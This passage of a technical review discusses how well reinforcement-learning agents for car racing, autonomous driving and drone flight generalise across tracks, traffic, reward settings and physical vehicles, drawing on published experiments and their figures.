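| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 49.92 | 51.78 | 0.07 |
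| Reinforcement learning after imitating Stanley | 48.31 | 50.44 | 0.06 |
| Standard residual policy | 49.84 | 58.03 | 0.22 |
| Attenuated residual policy | 46.24 | 47.11 | 0.00 |

The attenuated policy was only 1.9 per cent slower on unseen tracks. Stanley's times suggest that the two sets of tracks are about equally fast, so an easier test set cannot explain the small difference.

The standard residual policy's poor average comes mostly from one track, Istanbul. The policy crashed 1.24 times per lap there, which added about 31 seconds of penalties and brought its total to 86.42 seconds. On the other five tracks, it averaged 52.4 seconds, against 47.4 for the attenuated policy. Without the learned corrections, Stanley drove Istanbul in 52.27 seconds and did not crash, so the corrections must have caused the crashes. The policy failed to generalise to one track in six, rather than slowing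 down generally.

Trumpp and colleagues also measured how much speed the attenuated policy gains by specialising. They took the policy from the best of five training runs and trained it for another 500,000 steps on a single track. Its five-lap time fell from 54.90 to 52.49 seconds on Toronto, from 46.59 to 43.41 on Madrid and from 28.52 to 26.35 on Munich. The generalist was therefore 5 to 8 per cent slower than its specialised versions. Those versions had also received 20 per cent more training, which may account for part of the difference.

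Training method mattered more on these three tracks. Agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning and then specialised took 59.37, 47.40 and 29.43 seconds. The attenuated generalist was faster than all three, although it had never practised on the tracks. Comparing it only with these weaker specialists would have suggested that generality does not slow an agent down.

On the real Munich track, the generalist took 30.5 seconds for five laps and its specialised version took 28.1. The generalist was about 9 per cent slower, close to the 8 per cent gap in simulation.

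### Racing against an opponent

A race against an opponent can completely hide the speed an agent loses by generalising. In the drone duels of *Strategizing at Speed*, the rules limit the drone behind to 3 metres per second and the drone in front to 2. The drone that leads for longer wins, provided it breaks no safety rule. A generalist can therefore lose by overtaking at a poor moment, but is unlikely to lose by flying slowly on an empty track.

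The generalist trained on only four tracks but came close to matching the performance of the track-specific policies on new tracks. Its observation includes three points on the track ahead, spaced 0.75 metres apart and measured from the drone's position, so the same input format works on any track.

The training also differs from ordinary reinforcement learning. Two networks play against each other, and the algorithm calculates directly how changing each network's weights affects its planned path and the objective it is trained to minimise. An optimisation step then adjusts each path to respect the drone's physical limits. That built-in knowledge may partly explain why four tracks were enough, whereas Green and colleagues trained their drones on thousands.

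### Telling the agent about the car or its opponents

An agent can see part of the track layout, but other features may be hidden from it unless the developer supplies them. In *Towards an Autonomous Test Driver*, Subosits, Lee and colleagues (2024) provide some support for the prediction that supplying such features helps a general policy lose less speed. In a detailed simulation of a Lexus racing car at Fuji Speedway, they trained one policy on four set-ups of the car and included the set-up in its observation.

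| Car set-up | Professional driver's best lap | Agent's best lap |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 98.38 s | 96.63 s |
| Less front grip | 99.06 s | 97.46 s |
| Less rear grip | 99.13 s | 96.90 s |
| More grip at both ends | 96.82 s | 95.76 s |

The agent beat the professional in every set-up and changed its driving to suit the grip. At the first corner, it braked up to 3 metres later than in the baseline car when it had the better tyres, and up to 3 metres earlier when the front tyres had less grip. It performed similarly well on 100 set-ups between the four. By contrast, Subosits and colleagues note that an earlier specialist, trained by Fuchs and colleagues, became slightly slower when its tyres gained grip. But Subosits and colleagues do not report results for specialists in the four set-ups, so the agent may still be slower than a specialist would be.

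Results are less consistent when the context describes opponents. Moustafa and Dusparic (2025), in *Context-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing*, gave simulated scale cars two numbers that set how fast the opponents drove and how sharply they steered. In training, each number varied between −0.15 and 0.15. The test used the same track but widened the range to between −0.3 and 0.3.

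The experiments compared DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and plans with it, with two versions that received the context. The first version always used the context, and the second learned when to ignore it. Against one opponent of a familiar kind on a track called ESP, plain DreamerV3 hit the opponent in about 17 of 50 races, the first version in 9, and the second in 27. With three opponents on the same track, the second version had the fewest collisions and the first had the most.

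Moustafa and Dusparic point out that in every setting, one of the two context-aware agents had the fewest collisions. But only one agent, plain DreamerV3, ran without the context, and neither context-aware agent was consistently better than it. All the agents also completed only about half a lap on average before an episode ended. They had not learned to race reliably, so these results are about collisions and provide little evidence on the speed cost of generality.

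### When the cost is real

A generalist has to be slower than a specialist when the specialist has useful information that the generalist lacks. In the experiments by Green and colleagues, the drones see only the next two gates. A specialist can learn from experience where the third gate is and position itself for it early, while a generalist has to choose a path that works for many possible positions of that gate. Song and colleagues found that a drone on a fixed track could use what it had learned about the track to make up for seeing too little.

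Trumpp and colleagues' cars have a similar limit, because walls block the laser scan around corners. At Munich, the specialised version gained most in a left-right section, which it drove almost straight and at higher speed. That line helps only if the car can reliably predict the track ahead.

If a limited view causes the gap, showing the generalist more of the track should reduce it. Adding a third and fourth gate to the observation would be a simple test, especially on Kidney, where the drone generalist lost 37 per cent. The specialists should gain little, since they have already learned their tracks.

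If the gap stays the same, the cause is more likely to be the training or the network. Longer training alone did not help Green and colleagues, whose test score stopped improving after about 500 million steps. A larger network might help if a single small one lacks the capacity to drive well on every kind of track. Testing this would also require enlarging the specialists' networks, or fine-tuning the larger generalist on each track, so that the reference is equally well trained.

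## Driving experiments that vary traffic and scenarios

A gap in traffic is often safe only if the driver behind it slows down. A driving agent learns by trial and error which gaps are safe, so it learns to take small gaps if the other cars always brake for it and to wait if they never do. With the payoffs of the slippery-corner example, pulling out is worth the risk if fewer than about 3.6 per cent of drivers refuse to give way.

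Other road users are therefore part of the training distribution, but unlike a corner in the road, they react to the agent. Under self-play they also change during training, because they learn whatever the agent learns. If the agent learns that the car on the left goes first at a junction, every copy learns the same rule. The rule then works every time in training, and the agent gets no practice with drivers who break it.

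### Gran Turismo Sophy's opponents

Wurman and colleagues raced GT Sophy, their Gran Turismo agent, against a team of leading human players in July 2021. GT Sophy was faster in the time trials, where each car has the track to itself, but it lost the team races by 86 points to 70. It won a rematch that October by 104 to 52.

Between the two events, the team improved the training regime and the population of opponents. They also enlarged the network and adjusted some inputs and rewards, so it's impossible to tell from the two scores how much the new opponents contributed. The time trials do suggest that the agent's weakness in July was racing in traffic, not raw speed.

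The team added other kinds of opponent to stop the agent from running into drivers who brake early. They also included rare situations, such as the slingshot pass, throughout training so that the network would not forget them.

### Self-play with varied drivers

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) had much more success with self-play in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. They used their simulator, GigaFlow, to train one policy that controlled every car, over 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving. The policy outperformed earlier systems on recorded real-world scenarios, although it had never trained on human driving.

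GigaFlow's simulated drivers are copies of one network, but each receives its own randomly drawn reward weights, which determine, for example, how much reward it loses by crashing or driving uncomfortably. The network takes these weights as an input, so it can drive patiently or aggressively, and it meets both kinds of driver in training. This variety may be why self-play worked better in GigaFlow than in Gran Turismo, but the two projects also differ in scale, task and most other respects.

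### A self-play policy in unfamiliar traffic

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, tested self-play without that variety. They trained a policy for 100 billion steps, equivalent to about 300 years of driving, and gave all the cars the same fixed reward, which covered only reaching the goal, colliding and leaving the road. In their test suite, BehaviorBench, the policy controlled one car while a different model drove the others. By contrast, Cornelisse and colleagues' very low collision rates came from tests in which one policy drove every car.

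The main test uses 1,000 busy scenarios selected from Waymo's recordings. The score for each scenario is

$$\text{score} = \text{success} \times (0.2\,S_{\text{comfort}} + 0.5\,S_{\text{lane}} + 0.3\,S_{\text{centre}})$$

where success is 1 if the car reaches its goal without leaving the road or causing a collision, and 0 otherwise. The other three terms lie between 0 and 1 and measure how smoothly the car drives, how well it lines up with its lane, and how close it stays to the lane's centre. The table gives average scores multiplied by 100.

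| Planner being tested | Among copies of the self-play policy | Among rule-based cars | Among replayed human drivers | Change from first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 59.53 | 46.69 | 38.81 | −35% |
| IDM | 20.52 | 15.05 | 12.13 | −41% |
| PDM | 29.06 | 23.99 | 20.60 | −29% |
| SMART | 33.29 | 27.72 | 37.65 | +13% |

The self-play policy reached the goal in 96.9 per cent of scenarios when it drove among copies of itself. Its score of 59.53 is not a success rate, because the policy also lost points for rough driving.

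Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that the self-play policy, whose score fell by 35 per cent, overfitted to its training opponents. However, the scores of IDM and PDM fell by 41 and 29 per cent, and these can't have overfitted because they are hand-written rules that involve no training. The self-play policy did lose the most points, 20.7 against about 8.4 for each of the others, but IDM started with only 20.5.

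Some of the drop must therefore come from harder traffic. The replayed cars follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does, even if it is in their way. The rule-based cars do react, but only in a limited way. They use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), the same rule that appears in the table as a planner, which sets a car's acceleration to

$$a\,\bigl(1 - (v/v_0)^{\delta} - (d^*/d)^2\bigr)$$

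where $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ its target speed, $d$ the distance to the car ahead and $d^*$ the distance it wants to keep. The constants $a$ and $\delta$ set how hard the car accelerates. With the settings in this test, a car travelling at 10 metres per second wants a distance of about 16 metres. If another car pulls in 8 metres ahead at the same speed, it brakes at about 3.2 metres per second squared. But the formula has no term for a car that is waiting to pull in, so the driver does nothing to make room for it.

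Slow traffic can also be harder for a driving policy. In another test, the surrounding cars drove cautiously and often blocked the road. IDM's score was 39 per cent lower than among the self-play copies, and PDM's was 43 per cent lower, while the self-play policy's was 26 per cent lower.

### Collisions as a better test of overfitting

Collision rates are clearer than the combined score. The next table shows the percentage of scenarios in which the tested car caused a collision, for the busy scenarios and for 1,000 that Distelzweig and colleagues drew at random from the same recordings.

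| Scenarios | Planner | Among self-play copies | Among rule-based cars | Among replayed drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | Self-play policy | 0.5 | 4.0 | 21.2 |
| Busy | IDM | 1.5 | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| Busy | PDM | 0.9 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| Random | Self-play policy | 0.3 | 1.4 | 9.5 |
| Random | IDM | 1.4 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| Random | PDM | 0.2 | 1.2 | 4.1 |

In the busy scenarios, the self-play policy caused eight times as many collisions when driving among rule-based cars as among copies of itself, while the number caused by the two untrained planners changed little. This supports the overfitting explanation. However, the untrained planners reached their goals in at most 31 per cent of these scenarios, so they may have spent much of their time waiting, with few chances to hit anything.

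The random scenarios are a fairer comparison for PDM, because it reached its goal in 60 to 72 per cent of them. In these scenarios, switching from self-play copies to rule-based cars raised the self-play policy's collision rate by 1.1 percentage points and PDM's by 1.0, so these figures show almost no effect specific to the trained policy in ordinary traffic. Switching to replayed drivers still raised the self-play policy's rate by more than twice as much as PDM's.

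The self-play policy caused a collision in fewer than half of its failures among rule-based cars. In the busy scenarios, the share in which it reached its goal fell from 96.9 to 80.2 per cent, while the share in which it caused a collision rose by only 3.5 percentage points. In nearly all the other additional failures, it ran out of time or another car hit it.

SMART provides some of the best evidence that training traffic matters. It learned by imitating human drivers in Waymo's recordings, and it scored higher among replayed human drivers than in any other traffic. The other planners did worse among replayed drivers, so harder traffic alone cannot explain the results. Another possible reason for SMART's higher score, though, is that the recorded drivers were reacting to a human driving the tested car, so a planner that drives much like that human will fit in with their movements.

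Distelzweig and colleagues also tested saved versions of the self-play policy from different points in training. The collision rate stayed close to zero when the policy drove among copies of itself, but was about ten times higher among rule-based cars and did not steadily improve there. More self-play therefore did not teach the policy to handle rule-based traffic. It is less clear whether the extra training did harm, since harm should have made the collision rate rise as training went on.

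A more direct test would train the same network among rule-based cars, with the same reward and number of steps. If it scored well above 46.69 there, the self-play policy's training opponents would explain the difference. This test is feasible because the simulator lets developers mix rule-based and replayed cars into training. The published scores don't show whether GigaFlow's varied rewards would close the gap, because the network that Distelzweig and colleagues trained with them mainly served as traffic for other planners.

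The researchers' own remedy adds caution after training. PDM drives by default, and the self-play policy takes over only when all of PDM's candidate manoeuvres would fail. The system then simulates the policy's eight most likely actions for one second and picks the best. In busy rule-based traffic, this reduced the rate of at-fault collisions from 4.0 to 0.5 per cent, but the car reached its goal in only 66.7 per cent of scenarios, down from 80.2.

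### Training against different models of human drivers

In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) varied the training traffic itself, though on a much smaller scale. They used a simple motorway simulator where the agent chooses when to accelerate, slow down or change lanes and earns reward for driving fast and safely. They trained one policy with each of eight models of human drivers and tested every policy with all eight.

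Three of the driver models follow traffic rules fitted to recordings from German motorways, three are neural networks trained on the same recordings, and the other two accelerate and steer at random. The team used different recordings to fit separate versions of the models for training and testing, so no policy met exactly the same drivers in both.

Training a policy in the same traffic it will be tested in is not always best. Among IDM drivers, the policy trained with IDM earned an average reward of 26.9, but five policies trained with other models earned more, including all three trained with neural-network models. A policy trained in rule-based traffic would therefore be an imperfect baseline for the self-play policy in BehaviorBench, because some other training traffic might prepare a policy even better.

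Policies trained with neural-network drivers also did relatively well among rule-based drivers, but policies trained with rule-based drivers did worse among neural-network drivers. The neural networks imitated people poorly and, on their own, crashed in 45 to 63 per cent of runs, whereas the rule-based drivers almost never crashed. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues suggest that dangerous drivers gave the agent useful practice. But the two random models crashed in more than 90 per cent of runs and made poor training partners, so danger alone is not enough. The agent may need traffic that is difficult but still predictable enough to learn from.

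It is hard to choose training partners by how human-like their behaviour seems. One measure compared the models with real drivers on speed, acceleration, distance to the car ahead and relative speed. The model that scored as most human-like was the best training partner, or practically tied for best. In a second task, where a robot takes an object from a person's hand, the model that scored as most human-like on a similar measure was the worst partner. No measure the team tried was reliable across both tasks and all settings.

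The training set-up was otherwise the same, with three runs per driver model, so the experiment shows that the choice of driver model was a cause of the differences. Because the models differ in how often they crash, how varied they are and how they react, it can't show which property of the drivers matters. The total reward combines speed and safety, so it doesn't reveal whether a policy learned to take smaller or larger gaps. Each policy trained for only 40,000 steps, and longer training might change the ranking.

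### Competition between scenario mixes

A driving scenario has many features besides traffic, and a developer has to choose the mix. *Lamarck's Driving School* searches for a good mix by letting ten candidates compete over 12 generations. Each candidate consists of a driving policy and a description of its training scenarios, including the density and speed of the traffic, the gaps between cars and the shape of the road.

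In every generation, each policy trains for 25,000 steps on its own mix, and all the policies then take the same driving test. The best candidates pass on both their mixes and their trained policies. Of the ten candidates in the next generation, four keep a successful mix unchanged, three combine parts of two mixes and three have random changes. The name refers to Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that animals inherit abilities their parents acquired during life.

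The final test combines success, collisions and departures from the road into a score out of 100, and performance loss is 100 minus that score. Ordinary training on recorded scenarios scored 78.62, a loss of 21.38. The best policy from the search scored 83.98, a loss of 16.02, which gives the reported 25.07 per cent reduction in loss.

That figure needs some caution because it comes from a single search, while the baseline is an average of five training runs. The search also used 3 million training steps across all its candidates, ten times as many as one baseline run. About three quarters of the gain came from the part of the test based on nuScenes, a second dataset of recorded driving. The search had used other nuScenes scenarios to choose among its candidates, so the source was not wholly unfamiliar.

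A second result is more reliable. The team averaged the successful mixes into a fixed sequence of six stages and trained five new policies on it, for the same number of steps as the baseline. They scored 82.71 on average, a reduction in loss of 19.13 per cent. The sequence starts with dense traffic, moves to smooth, well-spaced traffic, then to fast, busy traffic, and later to sparse traffic on more complex roads, so it does not simply go from easy to hard. On Waymo's roads, collisions fell from 18.2 to 13.2 per cent. On nuScenes they hardly changed, at 21.9 per cent compared with 22.2.

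The five repeated runs are good evidence that the sequence as a whole caused an improvement, but they don't show which stage or feature was responsible. The same is true of the three policies described earlier, which began as copies of one policy and trained on different mixes. The policy that took a narrow gap and crashed had trained with 10.2 vehicles per kilometre, moving at 3.6 metres per second at the start of a scenario. These vehicles typically came no closer than 2.7 seconds behind the car ahead. The policy that slowed down early and finished had trained with 7.3 vehicles per kilometre, which started at 1.4 metres per second and typically came no closer than 3.9 seconds behind the car ahead.

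*Lamarck's Driving School* does not claim that any single feature was the cause, though the first policy may have learned to treat small gaps as normal. The cases also come from one test scenario after only 25,000 steps of training. Retraining the starting policy several times on each mix would show how often the same mix leads to different outcomes by chance.

### What the recorded car did

The make-up of the training data also matters when an agent learns only from a fixed dataset. In *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Noguchi and Yamamoto (2025) trained camera-based driving policies on such data, varying how the recorded car drove but not how the traffic around it behaved.

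The recordings came from running existing driving policies in a simulator built from nuScenes. Most came from a policy called VAD, with different amounts of random noise added to its planned path, and some came from a policy that moved entirely at random. A new policy was then trained on each set of recordings and tested on how much of its route it completed in 137 ordinary scenes and how often it crashed in 20 scenes with a sudden hazard.

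| Driving in the recordings | Route completed in ordinary scenes | Crashes in hazard scenes |
|---|---|---|
| VAD, low noise (0.1) | 36.7% | 30.6% |
| VAD, medium noise (0.2) | 40.7% | 45.0% |
| VAD, high noise (0.4) | 70.9% | 69.4% |
| Entirely random | 67.0% | 74.2% |
| Half medium noise, half high noise | 46.5% | 28.1% |
| Half medium noise, half random | 72.0% | 74.7% |

Across 21 sets of recordings, policies that completed more of their routes generally crashed more often in the hazard scenes. Noguchi and Yamamoto suggest that this comes from the values the network assigns to actions. Random recordings contain many absurd manoeuvres, such as swerving on a straight road, so the network assigns a relatively high value to carrying straight on. Low-noise recordings repeatedly show the same few ordinary manoeuvres, including the times they end in a crash, so the network assigns them low values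 and tends to stop instead.

However, the policies that did well in the hazard scenes were not safer everywhere. In ordinary scenes, the policy trained on low-noise recordings crashed in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 39 per cent for the one trained on high-noise recordings. A crash ends the run, so the low-noise policy's low route completion was partly due to crashes rather than caution.

Changing the amount of noise also did not simply trade progress against safety. Mixing medium- and high-noise recordings led to fewer crashes in the hazard scenes than using either alone. Adding low-noise recordings to that mix raised the crash rate from 28.1 to 51.2 per cent, although low-noise recordings alone gave a rate of 30.6 per cent. With only 20 hazard scenes and one figure per mix, some of these differences may be due to chance.

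The experiment kept the reward fixed while changing the recordings, so it tests the effect of the data directly. It shows only an association with randomness, however, because other properties of the data also changed. For example, the random policy crashed or left the road sooner, so its runs averaged 7.6 frames, compared with 11.3 for VAD with medium noise, and the network trained on random driving had less data.

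### Separating traffic from reward weights

In the earlier formula, making a hazard more common has the same effect on the agent's choice as raising its penalty. An agent could therefore learn a cautious policy from either dangerous traffic or a large crash penalty. To find out which caused the caution, an experimenter has to change one while keeping the other fixed.

Noguchi and Yamamoto changed only the penalty for colliding or for leaving the road or the route. They used the same recordings each time, an equal mix of medium and high noise.

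| Penalty | Route completed in ordinary scenes | Crashes in hazard scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43.7% | 46.2% |
| 10 | 46.5% | 28.1% |
| 20 | 34.5% | 37.2% |

Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 made the policy safer without reducing its progress. Doubling it again, to 20, made the policy complete less of its route, which Noguchi and Yamamoto attribute to excessive caution. But crashes in the hazard scenes also increased, which the formula does not predict because it assumes that the agent can always choose a safe action. In some of these scenes, another car drives towards the agent, so slowing down may not be enough to avoid a crash. Each figure again comes from a single policy, so the differences could also be partly due to chance.

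The reward-conditioned network of Distelzweig and colleagues takes the reward weights as an input, so an experimenter can change the driving style without retraining. The aggressive, normal and cautious versions are the same network, trained in the same traffic, so any difference between them must come from the weights.

In rule-based traffic, the aggressive version reached its goal most often, collided most often and drove least smoothly. The cautious version reached its goal least often but collided slightly more often than the normal one. Distelzweig and colleagues think hesitating in dense traffic can cause collisions. The normal and cautious versions have the same collision penalty but differ in other weights, including how slowly the car must be going when it reaches its goal. The experiment therefore shows that the weights as a group change how the car drives, but it doesn't isolate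 the effect of the collision penalty.

Rewards also affect racing style. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) trained agents in Gran Turismo 7 with rewards learned from people's preferences between pairs of recorded runs. Their method favours reward functions that rank the runs in the same order as the person did, and it produced more distinct driving styles than a standard method of learning rewards. Styles can differ in this way even if nobody deliberately changes the opponents.

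The paper also shows that reward weights are difficult to set by hand. Eleven specialists each adjusted the eight weights of a simulated moon-landing task more than 40 times on average. Agents trained with the resulting rewards landed on the pad in 20 per cent of attempts. When the specialists could also see a score for how well their weights matched an expert's preferences, the success rate rose to 63 per cent.

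A larger collision penalty does not make up for a lack of variety in traffic, at least in BehaviorBench. Distelzweig and colleagues trained a second self-play policy with a base collision penalty six times as high as the first policy's, and added rewards for comfort and lane-keeping. The second policy also rarely caused collisions when driving among its own copies, but its collisions increased even more than the first policy's when it drove among rule-based cars. Several parts of the reward changed together, so the higher penalty may not be what widened the gap. The penalty may not have helped because copies of a careful driver are also careful. Once collisions become rare in training, the agent seldom incurs the penalty, however large it is, and has little opportunity to learn which gaps a less accommodating driver would close.

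## Tests on physical cars and drones

A simulator can generate any number of tracks and opponents but use only one version of the physics, in which the tyres always have the same grip, the motors always respond after the same delay, and the sensors make the same errors or none. An agent trained in such a simulator has in effect practised with only one vehicle, and the real vehicle is a second one. Moving the policy onto it is therefore a zero-shot test even if the track stays the same.

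Small differences between simulation and reality can cause a crash. At 10 metres per second, a drone travels 0.4 metres during a 40-millisecond command delay, and a racing gate may be only 1.5 metres wide. *MuJoCo-Drones-Gym* (2026), which presents a drone simulator, describes motor lag and delayed commands as usually the largest effects missing from simulations of small drones.

### Randomising the physics

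The usual remedy is to apply domain randomisation to the vehicle itself, which makes properties such as mass, thrust and delay part of the context.

In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the simulator varies a racing drone's thrust, drag and inertia by up to 10 per cent either way and its mass by up to 5 per cent. It also delays commands by up to 40 milliseconds and shifts the starting position by up to half a metre. One aim is to stop the policy from memorising a sequence of commands, which could work perfectly if the drone and track never changed.

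Randomisation widens the training distribution only in the features that the developer chooses to vary. *AirDreamer* (2026) varies a drone's mass, inertia, thrust and motor response, but adds no noise or bias to the policy's observations, so its training distribution is still narrow in sensor errors.

The developer also has to choose where to centre the ranges. This normally involves system identification, which means measuring the real vehicle and adjusting the simulator until the two behave alike. *Race to Recovery* (2026) points out that this narrows the gap between simulator and car but doesn't close it, because the model is imperfect and a real car changes as its battery drains and its tyres wear. Its training draws each parameter from a bell curve around the measured value, so most episodes use a car close to the real one.

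A policy that scores well in simulation may still fail on the physical machine. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) compares policies trained with and without randomisation and sensor noise. On one level of simulated terrain, the policy trained without them had a survival rate of 95 per cent, compared with 91 and 94 per cent for two policies trained with them. Policies trained without them made the real bicycle vibrate strongly and fall immediately.

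### Four levels of randomisation on two drones

In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) measured how the amount of randomisation affects real flights. They used two racing quadcopters (drones with four propellers), one with 3-inch propellers and one with 5-inch propellers. The 3-inch drone has about half as much thrust for its weight as the 5-inch drone, and its motors spin about 50 per cent faster.

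The team fitted a simulator to each drone using data from manual flights, then trained four policies per drone. The first trained only on the fitted values. For the other three, the simulator randomly varied each value by up to 10, 20 or 30 per cent. A ninth, general policy trained on wide ranges of values that covered both drones. Every policy trained for 100 million steps on the same figure-of-eight track with seven gates. Policies earned reward for progress towards the next gate, with a penalty of 10 for a collision and a small penalty for rotating fast.

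In simulation, policies trained with more randomisation crashed less often on the drone they were trained for. As randomisation rose from 0 to 30 per cent, the crash rate fell from 0.6 to 0.0 per cent on the 3-inch drone and from 2.0 to 0.1 per cent on the 5-inch. But when the team tested each policy on the other drone, it crashed in at least 99.8 per cent of runs, even after training with 30 per cent randomisation. The general policy crashed in 5.4 per cent of runs on the 3-inch drone and 1.2 per cent on the 5-inch.

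A range of 30 per cent was not enough for a policy to fly both drones because their thrust parameters differ too much. The parameter is 14.3 for the smaller drone and 27.1 for the larger one, and adding 30 per cent to 14.3 gives only 18.6.

Each policy then made three real 12-second flights, the first with a full battery and the last with a nearly empty one. The table shows averages over the three flights, with speeds in metres per second. The simulated speeds come from repeating each flight in the simulator from the same starting conditions.

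| Drone | Randomisation in training | Gates passed | Speed in real flight | Speed in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-inch | None | 5.7 | 6.53 | 8.78 |
| 3-inch | 10% | 38.7 | 7.10 | 8.46 |
| 3-inch | 20% | 35.3 | 6.55 | 7.56 |
| 3-inch | 30% | 37.0 | 6.36 | 6.86 |
| 3-inch | General policy | 31.0 | 6.36 | 8.59 |
| 5-inch | None | 9.7 | 7.28 | 11.32 |
| 5-inch | 10% | 46.3 | 8.66 | 10.53 |
| 5-inch | 20% | 48.3 | 8.14 | 9.99 |
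| 5-inch | 30% | 41.7 | 7.00 | 8.01 |
| 5-inch | General policy | 46.0 | 7.82 | 9.12 |

The policies trained without randomisation were the fastest in simulation, but on both real drones they passed a few gates and then missed the rest. With 10 per cent randomisation, both drones could fly the track. Raising randomisation to 30 per cent reduced the real speed by 10 per cent on the 3-inch drone and 19 per cent on the 5-inch.

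Average speed is an imperfect measure of racing pace, because a drone can fly fast along a longer path. The smaller drone passed the most gates with 10 per cent randomisation and the larger one with 20 per cent, but the smaller drone passed more with 30 per cent than with 20. Ferede and colleagues report results for only one trained policy at each level. Three flights by the same policy cannot show how much the results would vary between training runs, so the small differences between levels are uncertain. The failure without randomisation is much clearer, because it occurred in all six flights.

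### Comparison with the corner calculation

The earlier calculation with hidden speed limits predicts a similar pattern. Suppose the corners have a limit of 10 in the simulator but 9.5 on the real track. An agent trained without randomisation drives at 10 and crashes at every real corner. If the training limits range from 9 to 11, the best speed is 9, and the agent gets through. If they range from 7 to 13, the best speed is 7, which is safe but unnecessarily slow.

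Under the same payoffs, the best speed is at the bottom of the range for any randomisation up to a third, so randomising by 10, 20 or 30 per cent should slow the agent by the same percentage. In simulation, the 3-inch drone lost 4, 14 and 22 per cent of its speed, and the 5-inch drone lost 7, 12 and 29 per cent. The agreement is partly luck, since a drone's safe speed is not simply proportional to its thrust or any other single parameter. But a policy that allows for the worst drone it has trained with would be expected to slow down by roughly this much.

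The general policy trained on far wider ranges than the 30 per cent policy for the 5-inch drone, yet it flew that drone faster and passed more gates. A difference in how motor strength varied during training may explain this. In the general policy's training, the strengths of a drone's four motors stayed close to a shared value. The 30 per cent policy appears to have trained with each motor's strength varying separately, so it also had to cope with badly unbalanced drones. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* warns that implausible combinations of parameters can teach a policy the wrong behaviour. Training a 30 per cent policy with all four motors varying together would test this explanation.

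The calculation also predicts that an agent will recover speed if it can identify the vehicle it is controlling. Ferede and colleagues gave the network the drone's true parameters and, separately, a record of its recent states or actions. None of these inputs clearly improved the reward in simulation. Ferede and colleagues suggest that longer training or a different way of presenting the parameters might help, so the network failed to use the information, but this does not prove that the information has no value.

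The team calculated a best possible lap of 1.07 seconds for the 5-inch drone. The fastest policies took 1.6 seconds in simulation and 1.9 in real flight. Most of the difference came from flying far from the edges of the gates. When the team required the drone to pass through the centre of each gate, the calculated best lap rose to 1.53 seconds. The calculation ignored drag, so 1.07 seconds is somewhat too low.

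### When randomisation matters less

*How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (2026) tests different amounts of randomisation on a small research drone. With little or no randomisation, the drone still flew level and stably outside the simulator, but it held its position less accurately, mainly in height. Too much randomisation made the controller significantly worse. The paper recommends randomising mass, inertia, motor response and thrust by 10 to 20 per cent, which is close to the best range in Ferede and colleagues' flights.

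*Crazyflow* (2026) reports stronger counter-evidence. A policy trained without randomised physics to follow a looping path stayed stable on a different drone, with a low battery, with a propeller guard missing, and with an extra weight of about a quarter of the drone's mass. The weight increased its error, but the policy still followed the path much better than a conventional controller.

The difference from Ferede and colleagues' result probably comes from both the simulator and the task. *Crazyflow* presents a simulator designed for accuracy, and a drone that follows a set path may have thrust to spare. A racing policy uses as much thrust as it can, so a small error in the model may make the drone miss a gate. These experiments differ in too many ways to show which factor matters more.

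Randomisation also did not always reduce speed. In the bicycle simulation, the policy trained without it averaged 2.41 metres per second, compared with 2.58 and 2.74 for the two trained with it. Each figure comes from a single training run. *MonoRace* (2026) describes a competition-winning drone whose developers tuned the amount of randomisation to balance robustness against performance.

### Learning on the real car

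Developers can train an agent on the vehicle itself instead of in a simulator. The agent then practises with the right physics, but usually on only one track and one floor at a time. In *Drive Fast, Learn Faster*, Hildisch, Ghignone and colleagues (2025) trained a one-tenth-scale car this way. They used standard residual policy learning, in which a neural network corrects a conventional controller. Their controller, called MAP, took over if the car left the track or turned too far from the planned line, and brought it back.

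After one battery charge of training, or about 20 to 33 minutes of driving, the corrected controller beat MAP by 9 per cent on the first track, averaging 9.56 seconds a lap against 10.50. To test generalisation, the team took three policies trained on this track and ran them on a second one. They then trained each policy there for another battery charge, and also trained three new policies on the second track from scratch. The table shows average lap times in seconds, with the number of times the car left the track in brackets.

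| Training run | No practice on the second track | About 20 more minutes of practice | Trained there from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.37 (1) | 7.85 (2) | 7.76 (1) |
| 2 | 7.78 (14) | 7.96 (0) | 8.05 (0) |
| 3 | 8.41 (7) | 7.99 (2) | 8.11 (5) |

Without practice on the new track, only the first policy was reliable, and the team had to stop the other two before they completed the required 20 clean laps. All three had done well on the original track, where they left the road no more than twice. The second policy could not reliably stay on the new track, but its clean laps there were about as fast as a specialist's and among the fastest in the table.

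More training solved most of this. The policies that began on the first track were only slightly faster in the end than those trained from scratch, averaging 7.93 seconds a lap compared with 7.97. Hildisch and colleagues put the advantage at 4.7 per cent, but these two averages give 0.5 per cent. The clearer benefit was consistency, since their lap times varied less and their cars left the track four times instead of six.

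The team also fitted tyres with about a quarter less grip. The corrected controller again beat MAP, averaging 12.50 seconds per lap against MAP's 13.45. But the team trained new policies for these tyres, so the result shows that the training method works with less grip but not that a policy trained on one set of tyres would work on another.

### Four tracks, then a fifth

RoboRacer is the current name of the competition for these small cars. In *Continual-RL for Generalization in Autonomous Racing on the RoboRacer Platform*, Siegert, Ghignone and Magno (2026) trained an agent on four real tracks in turn, two on a resin-coated floor and two on asphalt, for a total of 40 to 60 minutes. The agent then had up to 15 minutes to learn a fifth track on polished concrete, where the tyres had 30 to 39 per cent less grip than before.

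To limit catastrophic forgetting, Siegert and colleagues continued to train on old driving data, giving more weight to recent laps. They also addressed loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes less able to learn anything new. They used continual backpropagation, which resets units that contribute little, and a penalty that keeps the network's weights from moving too far from their starting values.

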